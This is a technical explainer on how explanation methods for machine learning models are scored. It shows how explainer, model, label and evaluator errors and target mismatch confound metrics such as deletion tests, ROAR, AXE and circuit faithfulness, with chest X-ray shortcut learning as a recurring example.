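# Telling explainer error, model error and label error apart when explanation methods are scored

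## What is an explanation score, and where can its errors come from?

An explanation method, or explainer, takes a trained machine learning model and reports what the model relied on to produce an output. For a neural network that diagnoses pneumonia from chest X-rays, it might colour the pixels that contributed most to the diagnosis. Developers use these reports to debug models, and auditors use them to check whether a model uses information it should ignore. An explanation score is a number meant to measure how good the report is. Researchers use scores to choose between explainers, but a low score does not necessarily mean the explainer is at fault. Faults elsewhere also lower the score, and two faults together can raise it.

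Explainers need comparing because they contradict each other. Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, ran four explainers on a network's prediction that a person was diabetic. Two widely used ones disagreed about body mass index, which SHAP counted against the diagnosis and Integrated Gradients counted in favour. Researchers have proposed many metrics for settling such conflicts. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, sorted the metrics from 362 publications into 41 groups.

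A tester scores a prediction by comparing it with the correct label, which was withheld from the model. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022) notes that interpretability metrics have no such hidden answer. Nobody has a record of what the model relied on, so the tester has to compare the explanation with a substitute, such as a region that a doctor marked, another explainer's output, or the model's response to an altered image. Whatever the explanation is compared with is called the reference. A reference should be called ground truth only if it correctly shows what the model relied on.

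### Three kinds of explanation

A feature attribution gives each part of the input a number for its importance to the output. Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), is a standard example. The user picks a baseline x′ that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image, and the method moves from the baseline to the real input x in small steps. At each step it computes the gradient, meaning how fast the model's output F would change if one feature changed slightly. The attribution of feature i is the average of these gradients, multiplied by how far the feature moved:

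IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The attributions of all the features add up to F(x) − F(x′), the difference between the model's outputs at the input x and the baseline x′. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness. They found that, in practice, 20 to 300 steps approximate the integral to within 5%.

Other explanations only select parts of the input: the five most important columns of a table, a region of an image, a few words of a sentence. Many metrics turn attributions into selections before scoring them, which discards the sizes of the attributions. Feature agreement, for example, measures what fraction of the n features with the largest attributions are also in the reference's top n. Rawal and colleagues describe a linear model with two positive weights, which serve as the reference. An explanation gets the same feature agreement whether the weights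 are 0.99 and 0.98 or 0.99 and 0.01, although the second feature matters almost as much as the first in one model and hardly at all in the other.

The remaining kind describes the inside of a model. A language model turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a long list of numbers, its activations, and few of these numbers have an obvious meaning taken singly. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that rewrites the activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three of them on Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model of that year. Their encoder computes how active each feature is, as fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ·x + bᵢ), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder rebuilds the activations as x̂ = b + Σ fᵢ(x)dᵢ, where dᵢ is the direction belonging to feature i. Training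 minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x)‖dᵢ‖,

so the autoencoder pays for inaccurate rebuilding and also for every feature it switches on. The largest dictionary had about 34 million features, one of which responds to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the rebuilt activations accounted for at least 65% of the variance. Up to a third of what the model carried at that layer was thus missing from the explanation before anyone had put a feature into words.

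Another language model usually writes the description of a feature. In the pipeline from *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024), a model is given 40 short excerpts on which a feature was active, with the activating tokens marked, and writes a description. A scorer model then uses the description to classify new excerpts by whether they activate the feature. Its success rate is one form of automated interpretability score. A high score shows that the description predicts when the feature is active, but not that the feature captures a step in the computation of the model being explained. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that they lack rigorous methods for testing the latter. The dictionary itself is also open to dispute, because *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026)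 found that a model's own neurons give a description as sparse as an SAE's.

### From the task to the score

Every explanation score depends on five steps. Someone chooses a task, someone or something labels the data, a model learns from the labels, an explainer describes the model, and a scoring procedure grades the description. Chest X-rays are a good example of what can go wrong in these steps, because researchers have studied failures in this area closely.

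Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used radiographs from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana. At Mount Sinai, a program inferred the labels from radiologists' written reports and marked a patient positive when the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than the other sites used. Partly because of this, and partly because Mount Sinai's patients were sicker, 34.2% of its radiographs carried a pneumonia label, against 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Under any single definition of pneumonia, some of these labels are wrong, and this label error is present before any model is trained.

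The gap between the hospitals then gave the model a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the data but isn't what the task is about. Zech and colleagues ranked patients by hospital alone, without using the images, and got an AUC of 0.861 on the combined Mount Sinai and NIH data. (AUC is the chance of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) A network trained on data from both hospitals reached 0.931 on new patients from the same two, but 0.815 in Indiana. A separate network identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai radiographs, in some images by using a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the frame. A pneumonia classifier that uses such a token has a model error even when its diagnosis is correct.

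Explainer error means that the explanation is wrong about what the model relied on. Sundararajan and colleagues give a simple example, the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. The only variable is x, and moving it from a baseline of 0 to an input of 2 changes the output from 0 to 1. But the gradient at x = 2 is zero, so an explainer that uses only the gradient gives x no importance.

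The scoring procedure can add its own error, called evaluator error. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool that edits a chest X-ray to add a disease, and uses it to look for shortcuts in current models. In every model, adding one disease changed the predictions for all the other diseases tested, so the paper concludes that all the models probably use shortcuts. But for most of the other conditions the tool was told to add, radiologists also saw an enlarged heart in 35–50% of the edited images. Some of the rise in predicted heart enlargement may therefore be correct, because the tool had drawn an enlarged heart. The general finding still holds, since the effect also appeared for diseases that the tool rarely added by accident, but the measured size of each effect combines the model's error with the tool's.

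Finally, there can be a target mismatch, where an explanation is correct but describes a different property from the one the metric measures. Consider the function min(x₁, x₂), which returns the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated Gradients raises both variables together in proportion, so x₁ is always the smaller one and gets the whole credit of 1. The Shapley-Shubik method, which the SHAP family of explainers draws on, switches the variables from baseline to input one at a time and averages over the possible orders. The output rises only when the second variable is switched, so that variable gets the credit in each order, and each variable averages one half. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between the two results "somewhat subjective". A metric that rewards one result gives the other a lower score, though each method is correct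 by its own definition. Metrics seldom come with a statement of which property they target, and *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (2026), which draws on eleven surveys of the field, lists this omission among five recurring problems.

The same thing happens with written descriptions. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in a Llama model that adds the name John to the output for two unrelated prompts, one about who wrote one of the Gospels and one about a password cracker called John the Ripper. An automatically written description of what activates this neuron leaves the name out. The description may still be a fair account of the neuron's inputs, but it will mislead a reader who wants to know what the neuron contributes to the answer.

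In some fields, people can trace a bad score to its source. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) sorts apparent mistakes on physics benchmarks into errors by the model, errors by the grader and defects in the question or its reference solution. Experts can do this because they can solve the problems themselves, but a heatmap over an X-ray has no comparable solution to work out. Dembinsky and colleagues observe that people looking at an unexpected heatmap cannot confidently tell a faulty explainer from a flawed model.

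### Why Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues faced this difficulty when justifying Integrated Gradients. One existing test randomly varied the brightness of the k pixels with the highest attributions and measured how far the model's score for the class fell. The test treated a large fall as evidence that the explainer had found the pixels that mattered, but the score may fall just because the altered images look unnatural and are unlike the training images. Another test measured how much of the attribution fell inside boxes that people had drawn around objects. This test is unreliable when the surroundings contribute to the prediction. On a photograph of a cabbage butterfly, Integrated Gradients also highlighted the leaf, and a box around the butterfly cannot show whether the network used the leaf or the explainer highlighted it by mistake.

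"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" reports that "every empirical evaluation technique we could think of" failed to separate artifacts of perturbing the data (evaluator error), faults in the model (model error) and faults in the attribution method (explainer error). Three researchers looked for a test that could do this and did not find one, which does not prove that none can exist. Later work partly avoids the problem by using models whose decision rule is known in advance.

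"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" responds by setting out conditions that any attribution method should meet, instead of ranking explainers by experiment. Sensitivity requires that if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and their outputs differ too, that feature gets a non-zero attribution. The plain gradient violates this condition on the flat function above. Implementation invariance requires that two networks with identical outputs on every input get identical attributions, however differently they are built inside. DeepLift and layer-wise relevance propagation violate this condition. The only methods that also satisfy completeness, linearity and a rule that unused features get zero attribution are those that add up gradients along a path from the baseline to the input, or average over several such paths. Integrated Gradients uses the straight line, which is the only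 single path that always treats interchangeable features alike.

The axioms rule out artifacts of the explanation method but not those of the data or the network, as Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge. Even the guarantee about the method is narrower than it sounds. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that for reasonably flexible models, including neural networks, a user of any complete and linear method can in general do no better than random guessing about how the model behaves near the input.

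A one-variable case shows why. Compare f(x) = |x − 1| with g(x) = 1 − |x − 1|, again with baseline 0 and input 2. Each function takes the same value at both points, so completeness forces the attribution of x to be zero in both cases. But at x = 2, f is rising and g is falling. The zero correctly describes the change from the baseline, but a loan applicant couldn't use it to decide whether to raise x, and might wrongly conclude that x made no difference. This is target mismatch again. The axioms guarantee that the method measures its own target consistently, but the user still has to check that it is the right target.

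### The errors in set notation

Let T be the set of features the model is meant to use for the task, U the set it actually uses, R the set the explainer reports, and A the set that annotators marked as the correct evidence. For any two sets, let d be the number of features that appear in only one of them. Explainer error is d(R,U), model error is d(U,T), and label error in the annotation is d(T,A). Label error in the training data changes what the model learns, so it contributes to d(U,T). Researchers can compute only d(R,A), because R and A are the only sets they have.

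This d obeys the triangle inequality. Suppose a feature is in R but not in A, and look at whether it is in U. If it is, it separates U from A; if it is not, it separates R from U. The same holds for a feature in A but not in R. Every feature that counts towards d(R,A) therefore counts towards d(R,U) or d(U,A), which gives d(R,A) ≤ d(R,U) + d(U,A). Splitting d(U,A) at T in the same way gives

d(R,A) ≤ d(R,U) + d(U,T) + d(T,A).

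A poor match with the annotation therefore proves that at least one of the three errors is present, but not which one. The errors can still be large when the match is good, because the inequality puts no upper limit on the terms on its right side.

Applying the triangle inequality to R, U and A in each order pins down the explainer error from both sides:

|d(R,A) − d(U,A)| ≤ d(R,U) ≤ d(R,A) + d(U,A).

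The width of this range depends on d(U,A), the gap between what the model uses and what the annotators marked. If the gap is zero, the two limits are equal and d(R,A) is exactly the explainer error. Scoring explanations against annotations assumes that the gap is zero. *Towards a Unified Evaluation of Explanation Methods without Ground Truth* (2019) argues that using annotations as the reference assumes a network cannot learn irrelevant objects. The pneumonia classifiers show that this assumption is false.

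As a constructed example, suppose an X-ray classifier's images are divided into four regions: the lesion, a tag that identifies the scanner, a rib and the heart. The model is meant to use the lesion, and the annotators correctly mark it, so T = A = {lesion}. But the sickest patients all went through one scanner, and the model has learned to use only the tag, so U = {tag}. The lesion and the tag are each in only one of the sets U and A, so d(U,A) = 2. Here is how four explainers would fare.

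| Explainer reports | Mismatch with annotation, d(R,A) | Explainer error, d(R,U) |
|---|---|---|
| tag | 2 | 0 |
| rib | 2 | 2 |
| lesion, rib, heart | 2 | 4 |
| lesion | 0 | 2 |

The explainer that reports the tag fails against the annotation even though it is exactly right about the model, while the lesion explainer gets a perfect score despite being wrong about everything the model does. The first three rows all have a mismatch of 2, but their explainer errors range from 0 to 4, the full range the bounds allow. Ranking by agreement with the annotation would put the lesion explainer first, and a hospital that relied on it would keep using a classifier that does not use the lungs.

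As in the last row, whenever R equals A, d(R,A) is zero and both limits become d(U,A), so the explainer error must equal d(U,A). When an explanation matches the annotation perfectly, the explainer is therefore wrong by exactly as much as the model departs from the annotation. Such an explanation is correct if the model uses what the annotation marks, but it fails to show any shortcut the model uses instead.

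An exact version of the inequality shows how the errors cancel:

d(R,A) = d(R,U) + d(U,A) − 2c,

where c counts the features on which the explainer and the annotators agree with each other and the model differs from both. For the lesion explainer c is 2, since it and the annotators both include the lesion and both leave out the tag, and 2 + 2 − 4 = 0. Cancellation of this kind need not be bad luck. An explainer that tends to highlight whatever stands out to a human eye, whichever model it is describing, will produce it regularly.

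Annotation mistakes can produce the same poor score with no fault in the model or the explainer. Suppose the classifier uses the lesion and the explainer reports it, but the annotator has marked the rib. Then d(R,A) is again 2, and all of it comes from d(T,A).

These formulas do not include evaluator error or target mismatch. If the scoring procedure can misstate d(R,A) by up to ε features, the range for the explainer error widens by ε at each end, though it never goes below zero. Target mismatch is harder to include because there is no single set U. For min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3), a small change in x₁ changes the output and a small change in x₂ does not, so one version of U is {x₁}. But both variables had to move from the baseline for the output to rise, so another version is {x₁, x₂}. An explainer that reports only x₁ has an error of 0 under the first version and 1 under the second,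 and this ambiguity cannot be resolved by more careful measurement. Numerical attributions obey the same bounds if the distance between them satisfies the triangle inequality, as the sum of absolute differences does. One minus the rank correlation does not satisfy it, so scores of that type need separate treatment.

To narrow the range for explainer error, researchers need evidence about U that does not come from the explainer they are testing. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) obtained some in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Their heatmaps highlighted markers, well outside the lungs, that show which side of the patient is which. This could have been an explainer error, so they swapped the markers between a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative image. The model's predictions moved in the direction the heatmaps implied, by significantly more than when they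 swapped random patches of the same size. The markers are therefore in U, but the test does not show what else is. The edited images were also slightly unnatural, and the random patches control for this only in part.

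## What does a fidelity score measure when inputs are removed or changed?

DeGrave and colleagues ran a fidelity test on a single feature when they swapped the side markers between two X-rays. Fidelity scores automate this kind of test. A program removes or alters whatever the explanation marks as important, and the score uses the model's response as the reference instead of an annotator's judgement. That response is evidence about U, the set of features the model uses. A fidelity score can therefore exclude model error and label error, but only if the tester records the right output, and removing inputs introduces new problems.

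### A deletion test, step by step

Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *EvalAttAI*, ran a typical deletion test on 5,000 images from CIFAR10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They ranked each image's pixels by the size of their attributions, replaced the top 5% with the average colour and measured the classifier's accuracy. They continued in steps of 5% until they had replaced 45% of the pixels. The score is the area under the curve of accuracy against the share of pixels replaced. A small area means that accuracy fell quickly, which counts in the explainer's favour. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with random noise in place of the attributions.

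An insertion test reverses the deletion test. It starts from a blank image and restores the most important pixels first, and the explanation scores higher the faster the model's output rises. Nielsen and colleagues found that deletion and insertion gave contradictory results.

The order of removal can change which explainer scores best. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) evaluates explainers for vision transformers, which process an image as a grid of patches. The test sets 196 patches to zero one by one, first starting with the most important and then, in a separate run, starting with the least important. The score is the difference between the areas under the two resulting curves. On ImageNet, a large photograph collection, the explainer BiCAM scored 0.382 and its closest rival, AGCAM, scored 0.369. But AGCAM did slightly better when the most important patches were removed first (0.161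 against 0.165, where lower is better). BiCAM's lead comes from the other order, which measures how well an explainer identifies patches the model doesn't need.

### Three formulas and a model with a spare

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, compare three established measures. Let s(x) be the model's score for the class it predicts on input x. Infidelity applies to a list of attributions φ. The tester draws a random change I, subtracts it from the input, and compares the drop that the attributions predict with the drop that occurs:

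INFD(φ) = E[(φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²]

Zero is perfect. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness apply to a selected set of features R:

SUFF(R) = s(x) − s(x with only R kept)

COMP(R) = s(x) − s(x with R removed)

Low sufficiency is good because the selected features alone keep the score close to its original value, and high comprehensiveness is good because the score falls without them. To apply these measures to attributions, testers usually take the k features with the largest values as R.

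Suppose a model outputs 1 if x₁ or x₂ is 1, and 0 otherwise. The input is (1, 1), removal means setting a feature to 0, and the explanation is {x₁}. With only x₁ kept, the input is (1, 0) and the output is still 1, so sufficiency is 0, the best possible score. With x₁ removed, the input is (0, 1) and the output is still 1, so comprehensiveness is 0, the worst possible score. An explanation containing only a feature the model ignores would get the same comprehensiveness. Only {x₁, x₂} scores well on both measures.

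The explanation {x₁} is true if it means that x₁ is enough to produce the output, but false if it means that the output depends on x₁, because x₂ alone would produce the same output. Comprehensiveness tests only the claim of dependence. For an explainer that looks for a smallest sufficient set, the score of 0 is therefore a target mismatch, caused by redundancy in the model. The redundancy is not a model error, since a classifier may well be better for having two ways of recognising a disease.

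In this example, the attribution with the best infidelity score depends on which removals the test samples. If the test removes one feature at a time, the output doesn't change, so the attribution (0, 0) is perfect. If it removes both together, the output drops by 1, so the Shapley attribution, (½, ½), is perfect and (0, 0) is not. If it samples all three removals equally often, no attribution is perfect, and the best is (⅓, ⅓), with an infidelity of 1/9.

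Fidelity scores can fail to penalize the opposite fault, naming too many inputs. Adding an irrelevant x₃ to {x₁, x₂} changes neither sufficiency nor comprehensiveness. In *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025) proved a version of this for graph neural networks, which make predictions about structures such as molecules. They showed that common metrics similar to comprehensiveness do not depend on how many irrelevant edges an explanation contains. They propose deleting a fixed number of edges from the explanation at random, so that irrelevant edges dilute the effect. When they enlarged one model's explanations from the top 30% of edges to the top 90%, a common metric rose from 18 to 21, while theirs fell from 54 to 34.

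### Opposite rankings from the same model

Shanklin and colleagues proved that the three formulas can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Their example has four features, all equal to 1, and a model score of 20. Removing features 1 to 4 one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1 points. The score is 1 with only features 1 and 2 kept, 5 with features 1 and 4, 6 with features 3 and 4, and 7 with features 2 and 3. The results for three candidate explanations are as follows.

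| Attributions | Top two features | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each measure ranks a different explanation best. The top row gives the exact drop in score from each single removal, so its infidelity is zero. But keeping only features 1 and 2 preserves just 1 of the 20 points, because feature 1 contributes mostly in combination with features 3 and 4. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can contradict each other only when features interact like this. If a model only adds up separate contributions, the two measures always sum to the difference between the full score and the score with everything removed, so a set that improves one improves the other. The proof uses a function built by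 hand, so it does not show how often real models produce reversals. Tests with decision trees are somewhat relevant to that question.

Nothing in the example is random or approximate, so better measurement would not remove the disagreement. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that fidelity is incompletely specified as a requirement. Everyone agrees that an explanation should be correct about the model, but that leaves open what the explanation means, which altered inputs it covers, and how to combine the results. The example of {x₁} shows that an explanation alone doesn't settle these choices.

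The argument is convincing for sufficiency and comprehensiveness, but weaker as an account of the whole field. Their framework only admits measures that compare the model's scores on the original and altered inputs, so agreement on that standard is partly a result of how the measures were selected. They limit their conclusion accordingly and leave open whether some choices, such as the replacement value for a removed feature, are matters of meaning or of measurement error.

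Their lending example shows why the choice matters. US lenders must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision, and researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed picking the reasons with the largest Shapley shares. Suppose a short credit history and high use of available credit together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect alone, while a past delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley method assigns 2 to each of the first two factors, so a notice with two reasons names the delinquency and the inquiries. Yet correcting either of the unnamed factors would help the applicant most, and someone whose credit use was misreported would have no reason to check it. Ranking factors by the effect of removing each one alone would fix this case. It would fail when either of two factors is enough to trigger a penalty and the applicant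 has both, because removing only one changes nothing, so both score zero.

### Which output to record

Shanklin and colleagues hold the predicted class fixed. If a model classifies an X-ray as healthy, s is its score for "healthy" both before and after the removal. Labels may have influenced the model during training, but the scoring doesn't use them.

If a fidelity score records accuracy, as Nielsen and colleagues did, it depends on the labels. Suppose a two-class model agrees with 84% of the labels, and a perfect explainer always finds the pixels whose removal flips the prediction. Agreement with the original predictions falls from 100% to 0, but accuracy falls only from 84% to 16%, because the flips also make the other 16% of predictions match their labels. With a model that agrees with 70% of the labels, accuracy falls from 70% to 30%. The same explainer causes a drop of 68 points in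 one case and 40 in the other, whether the disagreements are the model's mistakes or wrong labels. With ten classes the effect is weaker, since a flipped prediction seldom matches the label, but accuracy still cannot fall by more than its starting value. The three CIFAR10 models that Nielsen and colleagues compared started from accuracies of 84%, 70% and 68%.

If the label is wrong, computing comprehensiveness for the labelled class can give a good explanation a negative score. Suppose an image is wrongly labelled "pneumonia" and the model correctly gives "healthy" a probability of 0.9. Removing the evidence the model relied on lowers that probability to 0.4 and raises the probability of "pneumonia" from 0.1 to 0.6. Comprehensiveness is then +0.5 for the predicted class and −0.5 for the labelled class.

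Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, point out that a feature can raise a class's raw score, or logit, and still lower its probability. If a feature moves the logits of two classes from (2, −1) to (3, 1), the probability of the first class drops from 0.95 to 0.88. An explainer that describes logits will therefore look wrong in a test that records probabilities.

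### Inputs the model has never seen

In a deletion test, a prediction may change only because the altered image looks unnatural, which is the evaluator error that concerned Sundararajan and colleagues. Nielsen and colleagues note that replacing pixels creates sharp contrasts the model never learned to process, and that the choice of replacement value can drastically change the accuracy. Comparing with random removal only partly helps, because removing scattered pixels distorts an image differently from removing a compact block. For insertion tests, *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) warns that a partly restored image can get a high score even though the output no longer depends on the internal features behind the original prediction.

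Azzolin and colleagues compared two removal rules on explanations from three graph networks. Under one rule, the network LECI outscored GSAT 81 to 78, and under the other, GSAT outscored LECI 84 to 82. Those gaps are about as large as the variation between training runs, so they are weak evidence that the removal rule changes the ranking. Their firmer result is a proof that, for some models and inputs, changing the removal rule can move the score across its entire range.

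A score based on small input changes can miss an important feature. Rawal and colleagues examined one such score, the prediction gap on important features (PGI), which is the average change in output when noise is added to the top-ranked features. They built a model that outputs 1 whenever x₁ is positive, with data in four clusters centred at (±2, ±2). At the point (2, 2), mild noise never moves x₁ below zero, so PGI is zero for both x₁ and the irrelevant x₂. Noise strong enough to cross that boundary also produces points between the clusters, where there are hardly any data.

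Small changes also favour the gradient as an explainer, because it becomes the attribution with the lowest infidelity as the noise in the infidelity formula shrinks. The gradient of 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2 is zero, which was an explainer error in the earlier example but would get a perfect score when the noise is small. Rawal and colleagues argue more generally that the choice of altered inputs determines which explainer scores best, because explainers such as SHAP and LIME (which fits a simple linear model to the outputs on random variations of the input) already minimise a loss of this kind.

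Nielsen and colleagues propose an alternative with the same weakness. Instead of removing pixels, they add a scaled-down copy of the attribution map to the image. The plain gradient scored best, but the test favors it because, for small steps of equal length, no direction changes a smooth output faster than its gradient. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) raises a similar problem with scoring whether attributions add up to the change in output, because any method that satisfies completeness passes trivially.

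### Remove and retrain

In 2019 Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called remove and retrain (ROAR). The tester computes attributions for the whole data set, deletes the top-ranked features from every image, trains a new model on the altered images and measures its accuracy. Because the new model was trained on such images, their unfamiliarity should no longer explain a drop in accuracy. Many popular explainers did no better on this test than random deletion.

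Nielsen and colleagues object that the attributions describe the original model, but ROAR tests a retrained one. Suppose every image contains two equally good signs of a disease, and the original model uses only one of them. An explainer correctly reports that sign, and the tester deletes it. The retrained model learns the other sign, so accuracy doesn't drop and the explainer gets the worst possible score for a correct answer. The redundancy here is in the data and need not be in the original model. ROAR measures how much information about the labels remains after the deletion, which depends on the explainer, the data and what a retrained model can learn. Because ROAR scores accuracy, its results also depend on the labels themselves.

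Cai and colleagues found that features with negative attributions can also leak information about the class. For example, if stripes appear in 90% of tiger pictures and 30% of cat pictures, they are evidence for a tiger, so they get a negative attribution in a cat picture. Deleting the top-ranked features removes the stripes from the tigers but leaves them on the cats, so a retrained model can identify a cat by its stripes with certainty. Cai and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, deletion makes such shared features more informative.

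Their remedy is to keep the top-ranked features and delete the rest. With 90% of the features removed, they compared the plain gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) and Integrated Gradients on three image data sets. Under ROAR, all three explainers did worse than random deletion. When they kept the top features instead, Integrated Gradients came first every time. To stay closer to the original model, they also tried retraining only its final layer, on 10% of the training images, and got consistent rankings.

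Retraining one layer answers much of the objection about testing a different model. There is less evidence that the new scores are right. Cai and colleagues cite the fact that Integrated Gradients scores best as support, because they expect this from theory, but that uses the expected result to check the test. When Integrated Gradients did about as badly as random on SwinT, a transformer, they blamed the explainer. One possible explanation they give is that opposing effects cancel along its path, as they do for (x₁ − x₂)² between (0, 0) and (1, 1), where both features get zero. A version with noise added to the path did much better, which fits that explanation. But nobody knows independently what SwinT uses, so a faulty explainer and a faulty test would be hard to tell apart.

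Keeping features can also leak the class. If an explainer always marked the top left corner for cats and the bottom right for dogs, a retrained model could predict the class from the position of the surviving pixels alone, regardless of their values. Keeping also changes which features earn a high score. In the redundant model, it rewards {x₁}, as sufficiency does, whereas ROAR, like comprehensiveness, would reward identifying every useful feature.

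### Scoring without altered inputs

Rawal and colleagues avoid both removal and retraining with a metric called AXE. For each input, AXE takes the n features with the largest attributions, ignoring their signs. It then finds the k rows in the data set that are most similar to the input on those features alone, and takes a vote among the model's predictions for those rows. The score is how often the vote matches the model's prediction for the input. AXE uses only real rows and doesn't use the labels. For the redundant model at (1, 1), the explanation {x₁} scores well because the model outputs 1 for every row with x₁ = 1.

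The main evidence for AXE comes from fairwashing, the use of explanations to hide a model's reliance on a protected attribute. The tests used models from an earlier attack that favour men or white people on real data but fool LIME or SHAP into reporting a harmless "foil" feature. In all ten combinations of data and attack, AXE scored explanations naming the protected attribute above those naming a foil. PGI failed to do so in three of the ten, and PGU, its counterpart for unimportant features, failed in seven. Unlike AXE, metrics that rely on artificial inputs can be misled by models that behave differently on those inputs.

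But the foils made this an easy test for AXE because they predicted the models' outputs poorly, scoring 0.68 to 0.77, while the protected attribute scored at least 0.95. Suppose a lender's model uses only race, and postcode tracks race perfectly in the data. An applicant's nearest neighbours by postcode then all share the applicant's race, so the vote is unanimous and an explanation that names postcode gets a perfect score. AXE gives it the same score as an explanation that names race, even though the model doesn't use postcode.

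Changing n or k would not fix this. Rawal and colleagues require that a metric stay the same when only the model's behaviour away from the data changes. If race and postcode are perfectly correlated, a model that uses race and a model that uses postcode give identical outputs on all the data and differ only on combinations that never occur. Any metric that meets the requirement must therefore give the explanation "race" the same score for both models, although the explanation is correct for only one of them. Changing race while holding postcode fixed would distinguish the models, but it would create the kind of unnatural input that AXE is designed to avoid. A tester who avoids such inputs cannot tell which of two perfectly correlated features a model uses.

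AXE is better understood as a measure of how well the named features predict the model's output. Rawal and colleagues intend it that way, and they cite user studies in which good explanations helped people predict what a model would do. The measure is reasonable for that purpose, but it is the wrong one for an auditor who needs to know whether a model uses race.

AXE has some smaller problems even when used as intended. For the diabetic patient in Rawal and colleagues' opening example, it gave SHAP 1.0 and Integrated Gradients 0.8, but it does not use the signs of attributions, so it cannot show whether body mass index counted for or against the diagnosis. It also uses only the order of attributions, not their sizes, a fault that Rawal and colleagues criticise in feature agreement. An irrelevant feature can also score well if the model gives one output most of the time. On evenly spread inputs,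 the redundant model outputs 1 three times out of four, so with many neighbours the vote is always 1, and an explanation that names a feature the model does not use scores 0.75.

### Circuits

Similar choices affect scores for explanations of a model's internal workings. A circuit is a small set of components, such as attention heads, or of connections between them, that researchers believe is responsible for a task. To score one, they usually ablate everything else (overwrite its activations) and measure how much of the performance survives. Arora and colleagues, for example, overwrite with averages and report the result on a scale from 0 (everything ablated) to 1 (the intact model). Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices in such tests, including whether to overwrite with zeros, averages or activations from another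 prompt. No two of the seven earlier studies they reviewed made the same six choices, and they conclude that the scores reflect these choices as well as the circuit. In *Circuit Condensation* (2026), which normally overwrites with activations from another prompt, using averages instead left circuits for the same task with an accuracy of 0 in two models and 0.92 in a third. Redundancy also complicates these tests, because some attention heads are backups that take over when others fail. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) found that ablating heads one at a time identified the backups with an AUC of only 0.60 to 0.75, depending on the replacement value, compared with 0.94 to 0.97 for a ranking based on ablating heads in combination. Some findings hold across methods. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found that removing another task's circuit of heads and layers hurt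 a task about as much as removing its own, whether they overwrote with zeros or averages. A circuit can therefore do well on such tests because it contains parts the model needs for almost everything.

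## What does agreement or consistency between explanations show?

Fidelity scores depend on which inputs the tester alters and how. Comparing explanations with each other avoids that choice and needs no annotations. The meaning of a difference depends on whether the tester compares different methods on one model, repeated runs of one method, one method's explanations of similar inputs, or one method's explanations of similarly accurate models.

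Suppose one explanation reports the features R₁ and another reports R₂, while the model uses U₁ in the first case and U₂ in the second. By the triangle inequality,

d(R₁,R₂) ≤ d(R₁,U₁) + d(U₁,U₂) + d(U₂,R₂).

If both explanations describe the same model and input and answer the same question, U₁ and U₂ are the same set and the middle term is zero. Explanations that differ by four features then contain at least four errors between them, so at least one explanation is wrong about two or more features. With two inputs or two models, the middle term can account for the whole difference, so both explanations may be correct. In all of these cases, matching explanations can still contain any number of errors, because both can be wrong in the same way.

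| Comparison | What can cause a difference | What a match can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Different methods, one model | Explainer error, target mismatch | An error the methods share |
| One method rerun | Random sampling in the explainer | Any error that repeats on every run |
| One method, similar inputs | Explainer error, or a real change in what the model uses | A real change that the explainer misses |
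| One method, similarly accurate models | Explainer error, or a real difference between the models | A real difference that the explainer misses |

A match in any row does not rule out model error, because none of these comparisons checks whether the model uses the right features. The similarity measure can also add evaluator error to every row.

### Measuring similarity

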